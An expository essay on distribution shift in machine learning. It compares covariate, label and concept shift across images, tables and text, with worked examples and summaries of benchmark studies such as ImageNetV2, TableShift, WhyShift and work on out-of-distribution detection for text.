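# Distribution shift in text compared with images and tables, and whether text has been understudied

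## What distribution shift is and what kinds there are

Developers train a machine learning model on example inputs paired with correct answers, then use it to predict the answers for new inputs. Trusting those predictions usually means assuming that the new inputs and their answers come from the same distribution as the examples, so that each kind of input, with each kind of answer, appears about as often as it did in training. Distribution shift occurs when this assumption is false.

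Distribution shift is common in text. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, describes a translation system trained mostly on news articles that then has to translate social media comments. One claim is that shift in text has had too little attention, but Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, complained that research on shift had mostly covered images and language and neglected tables. Weighing these claims requires distinguishing several kinds of shift, which cause different problems and need different fixes.

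### The joint distribution and its factors

Distribution shift means that the joint distribution p(x,y) differs between training and the setting of test or use. Here x is an input, such as the text of a product review, y is its label, such as "positive" or "negative", and p(x,y) assigns a probability to every pairing of the two. Test data are in-distribution if they come from the training distribution and out-of-distribution otherwise.

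On its own the definition is too wide to be much use. It takes in, as Michel points out, a test set in which every label is the opposite of what it was in training, and no model could do well on both. Researchers therefore ask which part of the joint distribution has moved. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting it:

p(x,y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

Here p(x) is the frequency of each input, p(y|x) the probability of each label given the input, p(y) the share of each class, and p(x|y) the distribution of inputs within a class. In each of the three classic kinds of shift, one factor in a product changes while the other stays the same. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that predict students' answers, derives the three kinds from the two products, p(x)p(y|x) and p(y)p(x|y).

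In covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. (Statisticians call an input variable a "covariate".) The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then tested on cartoons. In label shift, p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays the same. For example, a disease becomes more common, but patients who have it show the same symptoms as before. Label shift has at least half a dozen other names, including "prior probability shift" and "target shift". In concept shift, which some papers call Y|X-shift, p(y|x) changes, so the same input gets a different label. The textbook's example is the word for a soft drink, which varies across the United States.

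A single set of texts can be used to produce all three kinds of shift. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, took Amazon reviews of books and electronics and turned the star ratings into two classes, positive and negative. They created covariate shift by varying the proportion of book reviews to electronics reviews, and label shift by varying the proportion of positive reviews. They created concept shift by moving the cut-off between the classes, so that a three-star review with the same text could count as positive in training and negative in the test.

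The kinds of shift can overlap and be hard to tell apart. A change in p(y) normally changes p(x) too, because a larger share of positive reviews means more of the words that positive reviews contain. It can also change p(y|x). Suppose the phrase "does the job" occurs in 10% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones. If half of all reviews are positive, a review with that phrase is positive with probability 1/3. If the positive share rises to 80%, the probability becomes 2/3, even though satisfied and dissatisfied customers write exactly as they did before. A change in p(y|x) is therefore not enough to establish concept shift; one also has to check whether p(x|y) stayed the same. When the input fully determines the label, a change in the class mix can meet the definitions of both label shift and covariate shift, so González and colleagues added the condition that p(x|y) must change under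 covariate shift.

*Dive into Deep Learning* suggests assuming covariate shift where the input causes the label, and label shift where the label causes the input, as a disease causes its symptoms. Two collections of similar reviews may call for different assumptions, depending on where their labels came from. If the labels are star ratings given by the customers, each customer's opinion produced both the text and the stars, which favours label shift. If an annotator read the text afterwards and chose a label, the text produced the label, which favours covariate shift.

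### Domains and the shift gap

Another way of describing shift starts from the sources of the data. A domain is a labelled source or kind of data, such as a hospital, a drawing style or a review category. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of datasets for testing models under shift, treat the whole of the data as a mixture of domains, each with its own distribution P_d:

P_train = Σ q_d(train) P_d and P_test = Σ q_d(test) P_d

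The weights q_d give each domain's share. In subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in training, but the shares differ, and the usual aim is to do well on the domain where the model performs worst. In domain generalization, the test domains are absent from training. One of their datasets contains product reviews, with each of 2,586 reviewers as a domain. Another contains online comments, with the demographic groups they mention as domains. The line between the two settings is not sharp, since a domain may be present in training but very rare. Describing shift in terms of domains is compatible with the three kinds above. Changing the domains' shares can change p(x), p(y), or both, and it also changes p(y|x) if the domains disagree about how to label the same input. Deciding what should count as a domain is harder for language than for data from hospitals.

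The standard measure of how much distribution shift hurts accuracy is the shift gap. Gardner and colleagues define it as a fixed model's out-of-distribution accuracy minus its in-distribution accuracy, both measured on examples the model did not see in training. A negative gap means the model is less accurate out of distribution.

### One classifier, two shifts

Take a classifier that labels reviews as positive or negative. It is right on 90% of short reviews and 70% of long ones. In the original data 80% of the reviews are short, so its accuracy is

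0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86%.

Now the website raises its word limit, and only 20% of reviews are short. Within each length the reviews are of the same sort as before, and so are the verdicts that go with them. Accuracy becomes

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 70% = 74%.

The shift gap is −12 points, and p(y|x) never changed. This is covariate shift, and the loss comes entirely from meeting more of what the classifier was already bad at. Run the change backwards, from mostly long reviews to mostly short ones, and the same classifier shows a gap of +12 points without being any more robust. (González and colleagues mention a real change of this type: in 2017 Twitter raised its limit from 140 to 280 characters.)

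Go back to the original mix and flip the labels of a random tenth of the reviews. The classifier's predictions stay as they were. It loses a tenth of its correct answers and gains a tenth of its errors:

0.9 × 86% + 0.1 × 14% = 78.8%.

The gap is −7.2 points, although no text has changed. Randomly flipping labels is a concept shift, even if it may look more like carelessness than a new concept, because the definition concerns probabilities. A review that was certain to be labelled "positive" now gets that label with probability 0.9. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) likewise treats the label as following a probability distribution given the input, which allows for noisy labelling. Moving a star cut-off would also be a concept shift, but a model could learn the new cut-off from new labels, whereas no model can learn which tenth of the labels will be flipped at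 random.

The second shift does less damage here, but it is much harder to notice. A word count would show that reviews have got longer, but the flipped data can't be distinguished from the original without labels from the new setting. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of shift detection in pretrained models for tables, shows that the harm a shift does can be very different from how easy it is to detect. In its tests, permuting the classes severely reduced accuracy, but a detector that monitored the inputs stayed at its no-shift baseline. Changing the class proportions hardly affected accuracy, yet the detector picked it up wherever the inputs changed appreciably. The detector seemed to pick up a concept shift on only one dataset, and that was because the sampling had slightly changed the inputs as well.

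### Why the kind decides the remedy

The standard correction for covariate shift is to reweight the labelled examples by the ratio p_test(x)/p_train(x). In the review example, a short review gets the weight 0.2/0.8 = 1/4 and a long one gets 0.8/0.2 = 4. Applying those weights to the original test set gives an estimated accuracy of 0.8 × 1/4 × 90% + 0.2 × 4 × 70% = 74%, which is correct and requires no labels from the new setting. The same weights can be used in training, so that long reviews count more. In practice the ratio is unknown, and the textbook method estimates it by training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones.

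All this depends on overlap, which means that anything that can occur in the target data could also have occurred in the training data. If the training set had contained no long reviews, their weight would be infinite and there would be no examples to apply it to. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) states this condition for language in terms of whole texts, together with any relevant facts outside them.

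Label shift allows a different correction. Because p(x|y) is stable, the classifier's error rates within each class stay the same on new data and can be used to estimate the new class shares. Suppose the classifier is right on 90% of positive reviews and 70% of negative ones, so it labels 30% of the negatives positive. If it labels 54% of a new batch positive, the true positive share s must satisfy 0.9s + 0.3(1 − s) = 0.54, which gives s = 40%. With more classes, this becomes a system of linear equations whose coefficients come from the confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier mistakes each class for each other one. The estimated shares are then used to weight the training examples when retraining the classifier.

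Concept shift has no comparable fix. A supervised model estimates p(y|x), so once that relation changes, the old labels reflect a relation that no longer holds. *Dive into Deep Learning* recommends collecting new labels and training from scratch if the change is drastic, or updating the existing model on recent data if it is gradual.

Correcting for the wrong kind of shift can give worse estimates than making no correction. González and colleagues compared methods for estimating the share of positive reviews in a batch. One of them, SLD, corrects a classifier's probabilities for a changed class mix, while another, PCC, just averages the probabilities. When the positive share differed by about 50 points between training and test, SLD missed the true share by between 2 and 3 points on average and PCC by 16. When they trained on electronics reviews and tested on book reviews, with half the reviews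 positive in both, SLD was off by 20 points and PCC by 6.5. The classifiers were logistic regressions on word counts, which are now dated, but the reversal is due more to what each method assumes about the shift than to the age of the classifier.

Gardner and colleagues think that almost all real shifts are an unknown mixture of the three kinds. The Amazon data support this, even for a change as simple as the one from books to electronics. The vocabulary differs, and so does the class mix. Of the reviews that González and colleagues kept, 58% of those for books had five stars, compared with 46% of those for electronics, and one-star reviews were twice as common for electronics. The relation between text and label may also change, since "predictable" is a complaint about a novel and could be praise for a battery. Theorists have responded with broader assumptions, such as the one in *Factorizable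 joint shift revisited* (2026), which covers a label shift and a covariate shift in succession. But even a broader assumption has to fit the shift at hand, and González and colleagues note that there is no general way to reliably identify which type of shift one faces.

### Rows, pixels and tokens

The definitions apply to any x whatever. Whether anyone can check them depends a good deal on what x is.

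In a table, each input is a row with named columns, such as age, income and number of previous admissions. Someone has already extracted these features from messier records, as Gardner and colleagues observe. Each column means something by itself, so an analyst can compare the ages in the training data with the ages in the test data.

An image is a grid of pixels, each recorded as one or a few numbers for brightness and colour. A single pixel means almost nothing without the pixels around it. But the grid is regular, and an experimenter can darken or blur a picture by an exact amount.

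A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Unlike tables, these sequences have no columns to compare, and they vary in length. The order of the tokens matters, and a single token such as "not" can reverse the label.

In modern image and text models, the earlier layers turn the raw input into a list of numbers, called a representation or embedding, and the last layer makes the prediction from that list. Lin and colleagues describe raw text as nearly infinite-dimensional, and a representation of fixed length cannot keep all of its information. A difference that a human reader would notice may therefore be missing from the numbers available to the model or to an analyst looking for shift.

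Where a model's representation comes from also matters, because a language model may have more than one training distribution. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large general corpus, typically to predict the next token. They may then fine-tune it on a smaller set for a particular purpose, such as sorting reviews. For a classifier fine-tuned on book reviews, "training" in the definition could therefore refer to either of two distributions, and a review of headphones that lies outside the second may lie well inside the first. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large pretrained models, warns that these models can still make unacceptable errors under shift and that they need adaptation for new tasks because their training corpus is fixed.

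## How shift is studied in images and in tables

Image researchers control how their test images are produced. They collect new images by repeating an earlier procedure, corrupt existing images by a set amount, or leave one style of image out of training. Researchers who study tables have less control over their data, but each column has a name, so they can check which one changed.

### New, damaged and held-out pictures

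ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and for years it was the main benchmark for image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second test set, ImageNetV2, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They collected pictures from about the same period on Flickr, the photo-sharing site used for the original collection, and gave paid workers the original labelling instructions. They then tested dozens of existing classifiers on 10,000 of the new pictures.

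Every model did worse, mostly by 11 to 14 points. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a network from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and a straight line described the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

By this formula, a model that scores 70% on the old test scores 57.5% on the new one, and a model that scores 80% on the old test scores 68.6%. A 10-point gain on the old test therefore corresponds to a gain of about 11 points on the new one.

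That slope counts against the explanation that later models had adapted to the quirks of the original test set, which researchers had been tuning models on for almost a decade. If they had, they should have gained less on the new pictures than on the old, but they gained more. Chance can't explain the drop of about eleven points either, since with 10,000 pictures it accounts for about one point in either direction. Recht and colleagues had carefully tried to avoid any shift, but they concluded that the two distributions differ and that the new pictures are slightly harder. When they built a test set from only the easiest pictures in their pool, the models recovered almost all of their original accuracy.

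This design depends on people agreeing about labels. Someone looking at a photograph can say whether it shows a golden retriever, and the answer should not depend much on who is looking or when. The classes also stay the same, so researchers can test a model trained on the old pictures on the new ones without modifying it.

Researchers can study shift without collecting new labels by corrupting existing pictures, because a blurred picture of a dog keeps its original label. In 2019 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich released ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, to ImageNet's test pictures at five levels of severity. The underlying pictures are the same at every level, so any extra errors come from the corruption, and researchers can plot accuracy against severity. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that networks since AlexNet had become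 more accurate on corrupted pictures mainly because they had become more accurate on all pictures. The additional errors due to corruption had hardly declined. The design's weakness is that its shifts are synthetic, so a model that handles simulated fog may still fail on pictures taken in real fog.

PACS, a dataset from 2017, contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes, including dogs, guitars and houses. Researchers train a model on three of these styles and test it on the fourth, a setup called domain generalization. The change in style is large and easy to describe, but a sketch of a guitar gets the same label as a photograph of one. In 2020 Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz put PACS and six other image datasets under a single protocol, DomainBed. They compared methods designed for unseen domains with ordinary training on pooled data from all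 the training domains. When they tuned every method with equal care, no specialized method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average.

Models pretrained on pictures and captions from the web have since changed these scores considerably. In 2021, OpenAI's CLIP matched an older network's 76.2% on ImageNet without having trained on ImageNet's labelled examples, and it scored 70.1% on ImageNetV2, compared with the older network's 64.3%. The benchmark designs are still in use, and PACS appears in experiments from 2026.

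### Holding out part of a column

Gardner and colleagues thought that tables had been neglected, so in 2023 they built TableShift, a set of 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks with data from hospitals, surveys, schools and lenders. For most tasks, they chose a variable, such as type of insurance, region of the United States or poverty level, and kept some of its values for the out-of-distribution test. This makes the shift easy to identify. When the variable is insurance, for example, the model learns from patients with some kinds of insurance and must predict for patients with another. But such data are laborious to assemble. The sepsis task alone draws on more than 40,000 files, and researchers can't gather personal records from the web as they do text and pictures, because the records are private.

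Gardner and colleagues used gradient-boosted trees as a baseline. These models combine many small decision trees and were still among the strongest methods for tables. Their shift gap ranged from −1.25 points, for predicting income in a new region, to −34.49 points, for predicting whether pupils at a new school would answer their next question correctly. Eleven of the 15 gaps were smaller than 7 points. Gardner and colleagues included only tasks on which well-tuned baselines showed a statistically significant gap, so these results don't show how often shift does harm.

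In a comparison of 19 methods, none consistently beat boosted trees, including neural networks designed for tables and techniques meant to make models robust. Some of the robustness techniques narrowed the gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, but they did so by lowering in-distribution accuracy. If a model's accuracy falls from 85% to 78% in distribution and stays at 75% out of distribution, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 3, but the model is no more accurate on either kind of data.

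As with ImageNetV2, in-distribution accuracy was correlated with out-of-distribution accuracy, at 0.81 across tasks and models. The four tasks furthest from the trend were also the four in which the proportion of positive cases had changed most. In-distribution accuracy and the change in class proportions together accounted for 99% of the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy. Even so, the methods in the comparison that correct for label shift did not remove the gaps, and they often reduced accuracy in both settings. Gardner and colleagues had measured only the change in p(y), and p(x|y) may have changed as well. For example, a new school may have more wrong answers because its pupils, its teaching and its use of the software all differ.

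### Separating the inputs from the relation

When a model that predicts people's incomes is trained in California and used in Puerto Rico, the people are different, and the relation between their characteristics and their incomes may be different too. The model's loss of accuracy combines both effects. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), Liu, Wang and colleagues separated them in a set of tests called WhyShift, using a method named DISDE that compares the two places on a shared population of the kinds of people found in both. If p(x) and q(x) are the densities of people's characteristics x in the two places, the shared density is proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), which is small wherever either density is small.

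Suppose the only two kinds of worker are employees and the self-employed. Employees make up 80% of the source and 20% of the target, so the formula gives a shared population that is half and half. The model is right about 90% of employees and 70% of the self-employed in the source, but about only 85% and 60% in the target. Accuracy then falls in three steps:

- source population, source relation: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86%
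- shared population, source relation: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 70% = 80%
- shared population, target relation: 0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 60% = 72.5%
- target population, target relation: 0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 60% = 65%

The population stays fixed in the step from 80% to 72.5%, so those 7.5 points are due to concept shift. The remaining 13.5 points of the 21-point drop are due to covariate shift.

Liu and colleagues ran 22 algorithms, each with 200 settings, on US census data and traffic records, and looked most closely at seven shifts. The last column below shows how well a straight line predicts a model's accuracy on the target data from its accuracy on the source data, where 1 is a perfect fit.

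| What changes | What the model predicts | Drop in points | Share due to concept shift | Fit of the line (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California to Puerto Rico | Income above $50,000 | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Mississippi to Hawaii | Change of address | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| New York City to Bogotá | Taxi ride of 30 minutes or more | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Nebraska to Louisiana | Public health insurance | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
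| California to Oregon | Severity of a road accident | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| New York, 2010 to 2017 | Public health insurance | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Mostly younger to mostly older Californians | Income above $50,000 | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The researchers constructed the shift from younger to older people by resampling, because none of the natural shifts between places was mainly a covariate shift. Accuracy fell by more than 8 points in 169 pairs of source and target, and in 87.2% of these the researchers attributed over half of the loss to concept shift. (The paper's introduction gives the figure as 80%.) The 169 pairs come from economic and traffic data, and most involve a change of place, so they are not a random sample of tables.

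The table also qualifies the linear trend between source and target performance found in ImageNetV2 and TableShift. Models that do better on the source tend to do better on the target when the inputs shift, but the ranking is much less reliable when the relation between inputs and labels shifts. Part of the disagreement with TableShift is probably due to how each team grouped its results. Gardner and colleagues calculated one correlation across 15 tasks, some of which are easier than others both in and out of distribution, and that difference alone is enough to produce an upward trend. Liu and colleagues fitted a separate line for each shift.

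The August 2025 version of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, first posted in 2023) expands the study to eight datasets and 45 methods. Across these datasets, concept shift is still the most common kind, and robust methods still do no better than plain ones. The choice and tuning of the underlying model mattered more than the size or type of shift that a robust method was set up to withstand.

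### The missing column

Concept shift in a table often means that a column is missing. Let z be a variable that affects the label but isn't recorded. Then

p(y|x) = Σ p(y|x,z) p(z|x),

where the sum runs over the values of z. If p(z|x) differs between two places, p(y|x) will usually differ too, even though p(y|x,z) is the same in both. Suppose that 80% of managers who speak fluent English earn above the threshold, and 40% of managers who don't. If 95% of the managers in one place are fluent, 78% of them earn above it. If only 30% are fluent in another place, 52% do. Without a column for English, the same row has a different probability in each place.

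Liu and colleagues found a case like this when they moved a model from California to Puerto Rico. They fitted one model to each place over the shared population, then used a decision tree to find where the two disagreed. The models disagreed most about college-educated people in jobs such as management, finance, law and teaching. Guessing that language mattered in these jobs, the researchers added the census survey's column for English proficiency, and the drop in accuracy shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same column brought no significant improvement when they moved the model from California to South Dakota, so a variable that explains one shift may not help with another. Where no such column exists, collecting new labels can help. Adding 250 labelled people from the group where the models disagreed improved accuracy more than adding 250 drawn at random from Puerto Rico.

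Named columns let the analyst see where the two relations diverged, form a hypothesis about the cause, and test it by adding one variable. The analyst was also very lucky that the Census Bureau had asked about English.

In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to use a language model's general knowledge to make up for missing variables. They wrote out each row in sentences like "The [column] is [value]", had a language model turn these into an embedding, and trained a small network on the result. They tested this on 7,650 shifts from one US state to another. Among the shifts where the best method led by more than one point, their approach won 85% of the time when predicting income, 78% for change of address and 45% for public health insurance. Further training on 32 labelled rows from the new state raised the insurance figure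 to 56%. Those rows added 1.2 points on average on the insurance task and 5.4 points in the 500 worst cases, so a few labels from the new state helped most where the shift was worst. These comparisons predate current models.

### Recent work on tables

Many tables also record dates, which allow a finer analysis than comparing two places. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, studied models that learn from past records and predict for later ones. Researchers often hold out the most recent training records for choosing between models, reasoning that these most resemble the future. Cai and Ye found that holding out records at random gave better results. Holding out the latest records forces the model to learn from older ones, and this lag does more harm than the realistic check does good. Random selection was unstable, though, so they designed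 a split by time that performs about as well and varies less.

Sometimes the columns themselves change between training and use, for instance when a sensor fails or a form drops a question. *TabFSBench* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for this problem, and in its tests performance fell linearly with the importance of the affected columns.

Pretrained models now exist for tables too. TabPFN and TabICL, two of the best known, learn from millions of artificial tables. They can then use the labelled rows of a new table to predict the labels of the other rows without further training. According to *When to Trust a PFN*, this pretraining builds in the assumption that there is no shift, because the labelled and unlabelled rows of each artificial table come from the same process.

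In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine such models on three TableShift tasks. The models that did better in distribution still tended to do better out of distribution. The reported losses ran from 0.003 to 0.060 in ROC-AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. These losses are not comparable with the much larger accuracy losses reported in 2023. ROC-AUC depends only on how scores are distributed within each class, so a pure label shift leaves it unchanged, while accuracy can fall sharply. In the home-loan task, where the class proportions change sharply, boosted trees had lost 22.6 points of accuracy. The newer models lost only a moderate amount of ROC-AUC on that task, which suggests that much of the earlier drop came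 from the change in class proportions.

The study is also small and not quite consistent. Loza and colleagues write that every model got worse under shift, yet they report that some improved slightly. They conclude that pretraining on real tables brings no extra robustness, but they classify TabFM as pretrained on real data while describing its training tables as artificial.

Average scores can hide much lower scores for some groups. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026), TabPFN's mean score was 79.6 when it stayed within one of three US states and 78.2 when it moved to another. Its worst-group scores were 66.8 and 64.2. Moving between states therefore lowered the mean by 1.4 points and the worst-group score by 2.6, while the worst group scored at least 12.8 points below the mean in both settings. An adaptation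 method designed for the worst group raised that group's score after a move from 64.2 to 68.3 on average, but lowered it by 5.4 points for the move from Massachusetts to Michigan.

Pretraining on changing data has not solved the problem either. One version of TabPFN was trained on artificial tables whose underlying process drifts over time. *When to Trust a PFN* tested this version and found that shift still harmed it on every dataset where shift had done real harm to the standard model. On PACS, whose pictures were turned into lists of features so that a model for tables could use them, the drift-trained version did measurably worse than the standard one.

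### Covariate shift in images, concept shift in tables?

Liu and colleagues argue that concept shift is less likely in images than in tables. People label a picture by looking at it, so the picture contains what they needed to decide. The same picture should therefore get the same label anywhere, unless the labelling is careless. But a person's income is a fact about the world, and a table's columns record only some of its causes. Zeng and colleagues say more flatly that covariate shift is prevalent in computer vision and concept shift in tables.

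Neither team measured the half of the contrast that concerns images. The half that concerns tables has better support, and the main evidence against it is weak. Gardner and colleagues noticed that changes in a model's predictions followed changes in p(x), with a correlation of 0.99. They suggested, as an exploratory finding, that covariate shift might explain most of what the class proportions did not. But a fixed model computes its predictions from x alone, so they will follow the inputs whether or not p(y|x) has also changed. The correlation therefore can't rule out concept shift. When Gardner and colleagues compared the shift gaps with measures of covariate shift and concept shift, they found no clear relation to either.

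The argument is good, but it is about where labels come from rather than the type of data. If photographs of houses are labelled with sale prices, the same photograph gets a higher price when the market rises, which is concept shift in images. If a doctor grades severity from a row of symptoms in a table and sees nothing else, the label depends on the columns in the way an ImageNet label depends on the picture. The contrast fits the usual datasets because image researchers have mostly used labels that people assign by looking, while the standard tasks for tables use outcomes recorded separately. Text datasets have both kinds of label.

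Shift in images can be hard to identify even when people can easily recognise what the pictures show. Olson, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Identification of Covariate Shift in Image Data*, list the poor readability of pixels among the reasons for this difficulty. They asked 60 people to find out how a set of new face photographs differed from an older set, using a tool that picked out suspicious pictures and showed similar old and new faces side by side. Across all versions of the tool, 58 people noticed that the new faces included hats, but only 26 noticed glasses, 15 noticed beards and moustaches, and 9 noticed neckties. Anyone can recognise these things in a single photograph, but it is much harder to see that they have become more common across thousands.

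Words are, if anything, easier to interpret than pixels, since an analyst can learn something by counting how often "refund" occurs in two collections of reviews. But image researchers can alter an input a great deal without changing its label, for example by blurring a photograph or redrawing it as a cartoon. When they lack such a change, as with ImageNetV2, they are in much the same position as anyone comparing two collections of text. Recht and colleagues measured an eleven-point drop in accuracy and showed that harder images caused it, but they had no precise definition of either distribution.

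## What counts as a different distribution in text

Text datasets are usually labelled by source, such as "news", "reviews" or "Twitter", and researchers treat each source as a domain. But "domain" has no agreed meaning in research on language. Barrett, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues observe in *Can Humans Identify Domains?* (2024) that people use it for almost any property of a text, apart from its language, that makes models transfer badly from one collection to another. Under that definition, a domain difference can't explain why a model fails, because the failure is what made it count as a domain difference.

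### Domains and varieties

Linguists separate several properties that the word "domain" runs together. News articles and social media comments typically differ in all of them.

| Property | What it describes | News articles | Social media comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Subject matter | Public events | Whatever users bring up |
| Genre | Purpose of the text | To report | To react, argue or joke |
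| Register | Language suited to the situation | Formal | Mostly informal |
| Dialect | Language of a region or community | Mostly the standard one | Many |
| Author | Who wrote it | Trained journalists | Anyone |
| Platform | Where it appears | Newspapers and their sites | Sites with hashtags, emojis and length limits |
| Time | When it was written | Sometimes decades ago | Since social media began |

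Michel collected Reddit comments to test translation systems trained on news and parliamentary proceedings. He found misspellings, missing words, slang and spoken grammar, often in the same comment. If a system does worse on such comments, readers can't tell from the score alone whether the spelling, the slang or the subject caused the drop.

Plank (2016), in *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP*, suggested thinking of all text as lying in a "variety space". Its dimensions are factors such as dialect, topic, genre and the author's age. A dataset D is then a sample whose distribution depends on those factors, V:

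D ~ P(X, Y | V)

A domain is a region of this space with blurred edges, and some of its members are more typical than others. In *Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP*, Ramponi and Plank (2020) recommend replacing the word "domain" with "variety". The space is hard to use for measurement, however, because nobody knows how many dimensions it has or what they all are, as Plank acknowledges.

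Her experiment shows why the usual labels are too coarse. She trained a program on *Wall Street Journal* articles to identify each word's part of speech. Its accuracy was 97.9% on other articles from that newspaper, 92.2% on emails, and 92.3% and 67.2% on two collections of tweets. Accuracy therefore differed far more between the two Twitter collections than between the first collection and the emails. In the second collection, 52% of the words were absent from the training articles, compared with 28% in the first.

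Unfamiliar words explain only part of the drop in accuracy. They made up 20% of the words in reviews by people under 35, the same share as in the newspaper's own test articles, but accuracy on the reviews was 86.5%. Across all her test sets, accuracy fell as the share of unfamiliar words rose, with a correlation of −0.70. The correlation disappeared when she left out the foreign languages and the odd Twitter sample. The program is now very old, but the two Twitter samples would differ from each other just as much if a newer program were tested.

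People can't reliably identify a text's domain by reading it either. Barrett and colleagues asked 12 annotators to sort about 9,100 sentences into 11 genres, and three people judged each sentence. The majority chose the right genre for 67.7% of single sentences and 81.1% of five-sentence passages. Agreement between annotators (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.53 for sentences and 0.66 for passages. When the categories were ten broad topics, agreement was 0.52 for both. All three people who judged "Is that all that's left?" labeled it conversation, but it came from fiction. A dataset's genre label can therefore reflect where a sentence was found without describing anything a reader could recognize in it.

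One way around this problem is to change fewer properties at once. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026), a study of classifiers that distinguish human from machine writing, includes one test that changes only the topic and another that uses a different benchmark, where the topics and the models that wrote the machine text may both differ. Performance fell on both tests, but only the first drop can be attributed to the change of topic.

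### Background shift and semantic shift

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, replaced this long list of properties with two. They assume that any representation of a text splits into semantic features s, which are associated with the label, and background features b, which are not. In a film review, "beautifully" would be semantic and "movie" would be background. Background shift is a change in b, as when a classifier trained on film reviews receives book reviews. Semantic shift is a change in s, mainly the appearance of new classes, as when a system for booking flights receives a request for meal vouchers. Real shifts often include both, so Arora, Huang and He classify each shift by whichever is more prominent.

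The split predicts what a classifier will fail to notice. If s and b are independent given the label, then

p(y|x) ∝ p(b|y) p(s|y) p(y) ∝ p(s|y) p(y).

The term p(b|y) drops out because b has the same distribution for every label, so even a perfect classifier's confidence carries no information about the background. If "movie" becomes "book" and the praise stays the same, the classifier's confidence should not change.

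This matters for detection, where the aim is to flag out-of-distribution texts so that a model can decline to answer or pass them to a person. Arora and colleagues compared two common methods. Calibration uses a classifier's confidence in its preferred label and treats low confidence as a sign of shift. Density estimation uses a language model trained on the in-distribution texts and treats improbable text as a sign of shift. To stop long texts from looking improbable merely because they are long, they averaged over the T tokens:

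score = exp[(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1))]

They tested both methods on 14 pairs of datasets. Twelve pairs were background shifts between collections of reviews or between inference datasets, in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. The other two were semantic shifts, made by leaving some classes out of training. The table shows six of the pairs. Its detection scores are ROC-AUC in percent, with out-of-distribution texts as the positive cases, so random guessing scores 50.

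| Training data | Test data | Shift | Density | Calibration | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | Background | 98.7 | 57.5 | +0.6 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | Film reviews (SST-2) | Background | 98.9 | 85.9 | −9.3 |
| Inference (SNLI) | Inference (RTE) | Background | 94.6 | 78.7 | −22.6 |
| Inference (MNLI) | Inference (RTE) | Background | 68.0 | 76.5 | −8.3 |
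| Five news categories | 36 other categories | Semantic | 60.2 | 78.9 | n/a |
| Four Wikipedia classes | Ten other classes | Semantic | 75.4 | 88.8 | n/a |

Density estimation did better than calibration on 11 of the 12 background shifts, with an average score of 88 compared with 67. Calibration did better on both semantic shifts. Two pairs are not many, but the results of a further experiment were consistent with them. Calibration improved as Arora and colleagues moved more news categories out of training. Density estimation improved when they instead attached increasingly long passages of unrelated text to film reviews.

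The first row of the table shows another shift that is easy to detect but does not reduce accuracy. The language model detected the business reviews almost every time. The classifier did not flag them through its confidence, but it was slightly more accurate on them than on film reviews.

### Detection with larger models

Arora and colleagues used RoBERTa and GPT-2, which are tiny by current standards. Later studies mostly measured how far a new text's embedding lies from those of the training texts. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, did this with a RoBERTa they had not fine-tuned, and it recognised texts from another dataset almost perfectly. On a background shift between two sets of film reviews, it scored 99.6, while the best fine-tuned version scored 89.3. On new categories within one news dataset, the pretrained model scored 81.6 and the best fine-tuned one scored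 92.5. Their explanation is that pretraining groups texts by domain, while fine-tuning splits that group into one cluster per class, and texts from elsewhere then fall between the clusters.

In *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023) tested eight detection methods and named background shift among the hardest cases. The same explanation probably accounts for this apparent contradiction, because all eight methods ran on fine-tuned classifiers, which, according to Uppaal and colleagues, have lost some of the information that makes such shifts easy to detect.

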